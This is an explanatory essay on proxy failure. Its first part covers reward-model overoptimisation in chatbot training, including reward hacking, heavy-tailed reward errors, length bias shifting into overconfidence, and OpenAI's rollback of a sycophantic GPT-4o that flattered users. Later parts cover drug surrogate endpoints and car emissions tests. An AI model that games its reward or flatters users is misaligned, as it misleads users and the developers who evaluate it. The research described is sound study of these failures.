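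The researchers chose the curve for best-of-n after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters began with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

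Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure cannot explain it. In the formula for noisy test scores, a higher score still means higher expected ability, however large the noise. Their example of extremal failure is answer length. If longer answers are nearly always better in the comparisons, the reward model will score length highly everywhere, and training will make answers longer than is useful. They had seen chatbots do this in other experiments.

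The gold model is itself a proxy for people. The simulation leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want, so real training could go wrong sooner than it does in the simulation.

The same pattern appears in other set-ups. Some newer methods fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, using only the scores of reward models that grade each step of a solution. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while fewer than 4% of the final answers were correct.

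### The price of another nat

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

The derivation treats training as a search for the best answer in a set. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is, on average, about σ√(2 log m) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any given prompt, so the labels cannot lead the chatbot to anything better than the best of about 2pM answers. Separately, a chatbot that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K),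 and the lower of the two limits applies.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena's published data, generated 600 answers to each and paired them off, which made 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached on new prompts using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192.

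For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so this result strongly supports the conclusion that gains grow very slowly with the number of labels, but only weakly supports the square root. For the larger proxies, the difference between the two was clearer, and √log M fit better than log M. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

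The two limits meet when K = log(2pM), so each extra nat of optimisation that a developer can safely use requires e times as many comparisons (about 2.7). This is the optimistic figure, because it comes from an upper bound. The labelling scheme that Aouad and colleagues constructed to show what is achievable needs e² times as many (about 7.4). Their experiments do not show which factor applies in practice, because the fitted curve has two free constants.

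Each additional nat raises the ceiling on the gain by less than the one before. The ceiling grows with the square root of the number of nats, so going from 4 nats to 9 raises it by only half. That increase would require about 150 times as many comparisons at the lower factor and 22,000 times as many at the higher one. If 2,000 comparisons were enough for 4 nats, 9 nats would need roughly 300,000 or 44 million.

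### Labelling the current model's answers

These figures apply when the developer chooses every pair in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Developers can instead collect labels during training, on answers from the latest version of the chatbot. These labels correct the reward model on the kinds of answer the chatbot has begun to give, which the original comparisons may not have covered. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

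Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, and training a new reward model on new labels before each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so new labels would reduce extremal failure but leave regressional failure unchanged. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so that the last round raises the gold score as much as the first.

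In practice, later rounds add less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each time, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far worked best, but this combines the effect of new labels with the effect of more labels. Reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first one, despite using the same number of comparisons, so new labels do seem to matter.

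The starting point of each round also mattered. Training the original chatbot afresh on the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's chatbot, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with the better reward model.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, has the largest reported reduction in labels. It updated the reward model and the chatbot together after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote 16 answers. The reward model had 100 small add-on networks that each separately predicted the labeller's choice, and the system sent the labeller the pair of answers on which those predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training with 200,000.

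The researchers expect a million such labels to be as useful as a billion conventional ones. That would mean the advantage of the new labels grows beyond tenfold as more are collected. The estimate extrapolates to 5,000 times the largest conventional run in the study, and a model simulated the labellers throughout. I would rely on the tenfold figure for this simulated setting and treat the thousandfold one as a guess.

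New labels are not enough by themselves. In the same study, earlier methods of continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. The choice of pairs to compare also matters. Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some existing schemes can keep collecting comparisons that give little information about which answers are best. In the worst case, the loss per comparison stays about the same for an exponentially long time.

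### When the errors have heavy tails

All of this assumes that the reward model rarely makes very large errors. The harm its errors can do depends on how rare the very large ones are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0 as x grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² is heavy-tailed.

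If the errors follow the 1/x² rule, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000 before training. If training makes the chatbot give such an answer once in every hundred prompts, its average reward rises by about 20, but it diverges from the original by only 0.08 nats, and the other 99 answers are no better than before. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 prompts, the reward rises by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that when the error is heavy-tailed, some chatbots can get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence while being no more useful than the original.

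Selecting the highest-scoring answers has the same problem. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, an answer with a very high score usually has both fairly high quality and a fairly large error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error. In that case, as the threshold for selection rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of answers picked at random. If large errors also tend to occur in bad answers, strong optimisation leaves the user worse off than no optimisation.

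Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores, but the text they found scored only moderately well and was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So these two models are probably light-tailed, though larger or newer ones may not be.

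Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of quality, which it probably isn't in practice. For example, an answer's excessive length can both cause a large error and make the answer less useful. This dependence may be why the gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments, which showed no sign of heavy tails.

### Limiting the optimisation

The KL penalty in the training objective is meant to keep the chatbot close to the answers that people compared. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. When errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a penalty offers little protection, because the chatbot can exploit them with almost no divergence.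 Capping the reward would rule out the most extreme cases.

Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. They are right that no formula predicts the peak for a new reward model, but a developer can save versions of the chatbot during training and ask people to compare them. Asghari and colleagues used their simulated labellers this way to pick the best version from conventional training. The new comparisons serve as an audit measure as long as nobody trains on them. This method finds the peak only after training has passed it, which is good enough when the developer can go back to an earlier version and the comparisons capture what matters.

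Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates may get an accurate score from the others. It doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same labellers. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and, when each had 70 million parameters, found no clear advantage over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score did much better, and nearly matched training one reward model on all the labels. Ensembles may therefore become more useful as reward models grow, but both of these sizes are tiny by current standards.

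### Penalising length

When developers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can subtract its effect from the reward. They usually do this for length, and Arena's style control makes a similar correction to its ranking. But training a chatbot to raise its score can then push it toward another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name and demonstrate this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

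They trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in an answer. They did four runs with each of two penalty sizes and four with no penalty. With the penalty, the answers got shorter, the chatbot expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

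That comparison shows what caused the change but doesn't fully explain how. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning steps and caveats, which alone could make a chatbot sound more confident and get more questions wrong. The experiment also involved only one chatbot and one reward model. Whatever the mechanism, a developer deciding whether to ship the model faces the same result, because the correction fixed the length problem but made the answers less accurate.

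Ordinary tests of a reward model would not detect that a correction for length had shifted the problem to confidence. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, where they can confirm that the score no longer depends on length. The chatbot then trains on the corrected score and starts writing different answers, in which confidence may affect the score much more. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no metric computed on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

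Their remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward model and examine the resulting answers. They recommend doing this with at least two starting chatbots, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as accuracy. This check covers only the features that someone has thought to track.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

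OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons.

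Several checks failed to stop the release. The model scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets. The company was researching problems related to sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up signal because it relied partly on the same buttons and the same kind of immediate approval, so a user who enjoys flattery would press thumbs-up and also prefer the flattering model.

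Only the least formal check detected a possible problem. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over their impressions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

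OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update. But nobody may have written a test for the next unwanted habit, in which case giving more weight to expert testers is more useful, because they can object to something that no existing score measures.

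## Judging drugs by surrogate measures

Drug regulators often have to decide, as OpenAI did in April 2025, whether to release a product that has scored well before anyone has seen its effects over time. The score is often a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood test or scan that a trial uses in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as feeling better, functioning better or living longer. Some of the best-documented examples of causal failure involve surrogates, because a randomised trial can show that a drug improved the measurement without treating the illness.

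### Why trials use surrogates

Surrogates make trials smaller and shorter. Suppose that during a trial 4% of patients on a placebo will have a stroke, compared with 3% of those on a new blood pressure drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group. Suppose also that the drug lowers systolic blood pressure (the higher figure in a reading) by 5 points on average, and that patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15. To detect that effect, the number of patients needed in each group is

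n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²,

which gives 2 × 7.84 × 9, or about 141. The trial can also finish much sooner, because blood pressure responds to the drug long before enough patients have had strokes.

DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, write that the cost of measuring outcomes directly is a powerful incentive to look for something cheaper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

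### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm had failed, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva record *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Many survivors also had extra, early heartbeats that started in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients usually did not notice them, but a portable recorder could count them.

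Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that patients with more frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, even after allowing for how well their hearts pumped, so it seemed reasonable that a drug that removed the extra beats would save lives. The FDA had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous rhythm disorders and for some milder ones with symptoms. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats were harmless. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

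Nobody had shown that removing the extra beats prolonged life. Beta blockers reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they affect the heart in many ways. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, though most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that a larger trial was feasible but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, began in June 1987 and planned to enrol 4,400 people.

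To enter the trial, patients needed a weakened heart and at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from the beats. The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether any worked. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's summary, a patient could continue only if a drug removed at least 80% of the extra beats and 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits, or 75%, passed this stage. The investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The comparison therefore included only patients in whom a drug could improve the surrogate measure.

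In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, after an average of ten months, was slightly higher:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
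| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, chest pain and new rhythm disturbances, were equally common in both groups. To a doctor who watched for side effects and checked the recordings, the patients would have seemed to be doing well. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack, so the excess could be detected only by comparison with a control group.

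The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not receive it. Patients who took it for longer showed no survival benefit.

### Why the extra beats misled doctors

The most likely explanation is that the scars left by a heart attack can cause both extra beats and sudden death. The number of extra beats therefore indicates how badly the heart is damaged, and predicts death even if the beats themselves do no harm. Encainide and flecainide removed the extra beats but left the scars, and they also did separate harm.

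Suppose, for example, that half of all survivors have badly scarred hearts and frequent extra beats, and 10% of them die within a year. The other half have few extra beats, and 2% of them die. Patients with frequent extra beats are therefore five times as likely to die. Suppose also that the extra beats are harmless, and that a drug removes them in everyone but kills another 3 patients in every 100. The overall death rate rises from 6% to 9%, even though every patient's recording now looks like that of someone with a 2% risk.

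How the real drugs killed patients is less certain, and the trial's investigators described the mechanism as unknown. The drugs block the sodium channels through which each heartbeat's electrical signal spreads. Maloney suggested that a drug of this kind could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more vulnerable when its blood supply fell. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) likewise attributes the deaths to scars and remaining poor blood flow. The trial also doesn't prove that the extra beats are harmless, because removing them may have saved a few patients while the drugs killed more in another way.

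The CAST investigators warned in their preliminary report that the result might not apply to other patients, but later guidelines extended the warnings against the drugs to related drugs and to people with other forms of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that this went beyond the evidence. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had undergone procedures to restore blood flow, which are now routine. This criticism of the guidelines is fair, but it doesn't justify going back to judging these drugs by the number of abnormal heartbeats.

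### Torcetrapib

Cholesterol is also used as a surrogate, and there is good evidence that lowering it can help. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. People with high LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart attacks, while those with high HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer. Statins, which lower LDL, prevent some heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a drug developed by Pfizer, blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles, which lowers LDL and raises HDL.

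*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of ILLUMINATE, a trial in which 15,067 people already taking a statin also received either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by about 25% in the torcetrapib group. Yet deaths were 58% more frequent than in the placebo group, and major cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent. The organisers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

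Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which at first seemed to explain some of the deaths, but patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). This is only a correlation, so it weakens the blood pressure explanation without ruling it out. The investigators also considered a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and possible harm from blocking the protein itself, but they did not settle the cause.

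Imaging trials had found that torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, as Rader noted in a commentary published with the results. This suggests that the better cholesterol readings did little good, even leaving aside any separate harm from the drug. Similarly, hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, but it increased cardiac events among postmenopausal women in a randomised trial. The benefit of lowering cholesterol with statins is therefore weak evidence that a drug that lowers it another way will help patients.

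### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the problem its standard statistical form. He defined a surrogate by what a trial can conclude from it. If a test for a treatment effect on the measurement is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome, the measurement is a surrogate for that outcome. To make this usable, he set two main conditions. In his notation, T is the time of death, x is the treatment, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ is the death rate at time t among those still alive. The conditions are

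λ_T(t | S(t), x) = λ_T(t | S(t)) and λ_T(t | S(t)) ≠ λ_T(t).

The inequality requires the surrogate to carry some information about who will die. The equation is much stricter, requiring the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment, so that once we know a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction.

In the made-up example above, the number of extra beats satisfies the inequality but not the equation. Among people with few extra beats, 2% of the untreated and 9% of the treated die. Even if the drug did no harm, 6% of this treated group would die, because it still includes the people with scarred hearts. The equation would hold only if the beats themselves had caused the extra deaths and the drug did nothing but remove them. Everyone with few extra beats would then have a 2% risk, with or without the drug.

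The condition includes the treatment, so Prentice concluded that no measurement is likely to be a surrogate for every purpose. Blood pressure might be a surrogate when comparing two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one when comparing cholesterol drugs. Researchers might use smoking records to judge whether an education programme will prevent lung cancer, but they cannot use them to judge whether a preventive pill will.

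His longest example concerns breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis face the same risk. Any change that helps meet one requirement tends to make the other harder to meet.

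Molenberghs et al. (2002) report that the criteria are difficult to verify and that they match Prentice's own definition only when both measurements are binary, such as alive or dead. A trial that finds no remaining treatment effect may have been too small to detect one. Checking the equation for a new drug also requires data on deaths among people taking that drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

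### What can go wrong between surrogate and outcome

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and sorted the failures by cause. The surrogate may not be part of the process by which the disease does harm, as was probably true of the extra beats. The disease may do harm in several ways, while the drug affects only the one that the surrogate tracks. The drug may also have effects unrelated to the disease, which is one possible explanation for the torcetrapib deaths.

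Fleming and DeMets also described the opposite error, in which a drug helps in a way that the surrogate does not measure. Maloney notes, for example, that the effect of beta blockers on survival appeared unrelated to removing extra beats. Researchers who judged every heart drug by the number of extra beats could have rejected a drug that saves lives.

### Comparing effects across trials

A more practical test uses many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, distinguish validation at the level of the patient from validation at the level of the trial. At the patient level, the question is whether people with better surrogate readings tend to have better outcomes. At the trial level, it is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome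 more. If α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i and β_i is its effect on the outcome, the simplest version fits the line

β_i = a + bα_i + error.

The trial-level R² is the share of variation in β that the line explains. It measures how well a new drug's effect on the surrogate would predict its effect on patients.

Suppose four trials of blood pressure drugs lower systolic pressure by 4, 6, 8 and 12 points and reduce strokes by 13, 19, 27 and 38%. Strokes fall roughly in proportion to the drop in pressure, so someone who knows only that a fifth drug lowers pressure by 10 points can predict about 32% fewer strokes. These figures are invented, but according to the FDA, many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces the risk of stroke.

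The count of extra heartbeats fails this test. All three CAST drugs removed most of the extra beats, but none reduced deaths, while beta blockers did reduce deaths, apparently by other means. Yet the count was a good predictor of death in individual patients. Such a correlation is not enough, because patients differ in many ways that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Randomisation balances those differences between the two groups, so comparing effects across trials comes much closer to showing what happens when a drug changes the surrogate.

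The trial-level test needs many large trials that ran long enough to measure outcomes, which a new surrogate rarely has. The treatments in different trials may also differ in ways other than their effect on the surrogate. A line fitted to statin trials would have predicted a benefit from torcetrapib's effect on LDL cholesterol. The prediction is less reliable for a drug that works in a new way than for one of the same kind as those used to fit the line.

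### Surrogates that held up

Surrogates have also brought effective drugs to patients years sooner. The amount of HIV in the blood is probably the best example. HIV kills by destroying the immune system, and antiviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, so the surrogate measures both the cause of the disease and what the drugs act on. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists undetectable virus as grounds for traditional (full) approval. For patients who have already tried many drugs, it lists a reduction of more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly threefold.

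Waiting for outcomes can also harm patients. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a vendor's compilation of published figures, cites an FDA estimate that early approval on surrogates brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner. Someone with an untreatable cancer may not live another three years, so a drug that probably works can be worth the risk. The patients in CAST had few or no symptoms from their extra beats, so they would have lost little by waiting for a proper trial. The right standard of evidence therefore depends on how badly off patients would be without the drug, as well as on how good the surrogate is.

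### Provisional approval

In 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. It accepts a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, whereas traditional approval requires one that is "known to predict" it. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

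The law also requires the FDA to publish the surrogates it accepts and to update the list every six months. Each entry gives the disease, the patients, the type of approval and how the drug works. The FDA accepts blood pressure as a surrogate whatever the drug's mechanism, but LDL cholesterol only for lipid-lowering drugs. Reduced amyloid plaque in the brain supports accelerated approval of antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. Bone density can support approval of an osteoporosis drug for men, but only after the drug has reduced spinal fractures in postmenopausal women.

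The FDA decides each application separately and does not treat a listing as permission to use a surrogate elsewhere. If confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the agency stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it off the list. This is a form of maintenance, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. Joshua Wallach, a researcher quoted by MDedge, called the table a great first step but complained that it lacks a column for the evidence behind each surrogate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites reviews that found many supposedly validated surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to any clinical outcome. Leaving out failed surrogates also makes it harder for researchers to learn from them.

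IntuitionLabs cites a count of 344 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2024. Of these, 54% had become full approvals, the FDA or the company had withdrawn 13%, and 32% were still awaiting confirmation. About four in five of those with an outcome had therefore become full approvals. That figure probably overstates how reliable the surrogates are, because drugs with disappointing or delayed trials may remain unresolved for years. A confirmatory trial can also measure another surrogate, such as the time until a tumour grows, so full approval does not always mean that patients live longer.

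### Makena and the speed of correction

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. In the original trial, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks, and the FDA judged this reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. The results of the confirmatory trial, which came only in 2019, showed that the drug neither prevented early births nor improved the health of newborns. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and a hearing took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023.

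Getting a result took about eight of those years, and acting on it took four. The error was in the evidence from the first trial. Because the drug had failed to change the surrogate as well, the result did not show that early birth is a poor guide to a baby's health. A confirmatory trial can catch this kind of error as well as a surrogate that fails to predict the outcome, but patients are protected only once someone acts on the result.

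Approving a drug can slow the trial meant to confirm its benefit, because once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, describes a long-standing complaint that companies finish confirmatory trials late or not at all. According to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025), the original regulations already allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug if the company failed to pursue its trial with "due diligence". But for three decades the agency never defined the phrase.

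### The powers added in 2022

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves a drug, or within a set time afterwards. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had already begun asking some companies to do this. The law gave it explicit authority. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and let the FDA set conditions such as enrolment targets and milestones.

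The FDA has since published two draft guidances explaining how it would use these powers. Under its revised general guidance, it would set the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day of approval, and would refuse accelerated approval if an adequate trial were not feasible (RAPS, *Accelerated approval*). In *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (January 2025), the FDA proposed how to decide whether a trial has started.

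Makena's confirmatory trial began recruiting in 2009, two years before approval, so an early start alone would not have been enough. Enrolment targets might have revealed sooner that the trial was moving too slowly, and the faster withdrawal procedure could have shortened the four years between the trial's result and the drug's withdrawal. Long deadlines remain common. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs* (2026), a study of single-arm trials in China and the United States, found that the FDA allowed more than five years for 34.2% of confirmatory trials. China's regulator did so for 2.9%, though most of its reports gave no definite deadline.

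In January 2025, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 24 drugs with accelerated approval and had concerns about the FDA's decisions on three. In some cases, the agency relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan, or approved a drug despite the reservations of its own reviewers or advisers. According to IntuitionLabs, two of the three drugs are no longer on the market, and the confirmatory trial for the third is late. The audit covered how the FDA made its decisions, so it does not measure how often the surrogates were wrong.

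Two more drugs were withdrawn after confirmatory trials revealed harms that their surrogate measures could not have detected. In December 2025, the FDA recorded the withdrawal of Andexxa, which reverses the effect of certain blood thinners. It had received accelerated approval in 2018 because it changed a laboratory measure of clotting. In the confirmatory trial, 14.6% of patients who received Andexxa developed blood clots, compared with 6.9% of those who received usual care. In June 2026, the FDA recorded the withdrawal of the cancer drug Tazverik, approved in 2020, after a confirmatory trial found more new blood cancers among patients taking it.

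Problems with the rigour and completion of confirmatory trials remain under the new rules, and were on the agenda of an October panel, Penn LDI's *The Unfinished Business of Reforming the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). The rules also don't cover many decisions that rest on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Regular approval does not carry the same automatic duty to run a confirmatory trial, so for many of these uses no one is required to check whether the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit to patients.

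## Testing car emissions in the laboratory

For many years, European car regulators also had no routine check on whether their proxy, a laboratory test, predicted emissions on the road. The test measured the carbon dioxide (CO2) from each new model before it went on sale, and taxes and legal limits depended on the result. Carmakers got steadily better at producing low results, but emissions on the road fell much less. This is mostly adversarial failure, and it is unusually well documented because drivers logged their fuel use before and after regulators changed the test.

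### The European driving cycle

Until 2017, new models went through the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels much as air and friction do on a road. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres, at an average of roughly 34 km/h. The car was stationary for almost a quarter of the time. Every model followed the same pattern indoors, which made the results repeatable and easy to compare.

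The laboratory test was meant to estimate how much CO2 a car would emit in ordinary use. Nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as CO2, so the result was also a proxy for fuel consumption.

Many governments based car taxes on the official value. In 2009, after about ten years of voluntary commitments had brought little progress, the EU also set binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The target for 2015 was 130 grams per kilometre. Today, a carmaker that misses its limit pays €95 for each gram over, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year. The pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026) calculates in *Good on Paper* that missing the limit by 5 grams on a million cars would cost €475 million. Carmakers could avoid such fines by building cleaner cars, but it was often cheaper to get lower test results from similar cars.

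### The gap from 2001 to 2017

The main record of cars' emissions on the road comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. These included websites where drivers log their fuel purchases and distances travelled, fuel-card records from company fleets, and road tests by car magazines. The report expresses the gap between real and official emissions as a share of the official value.

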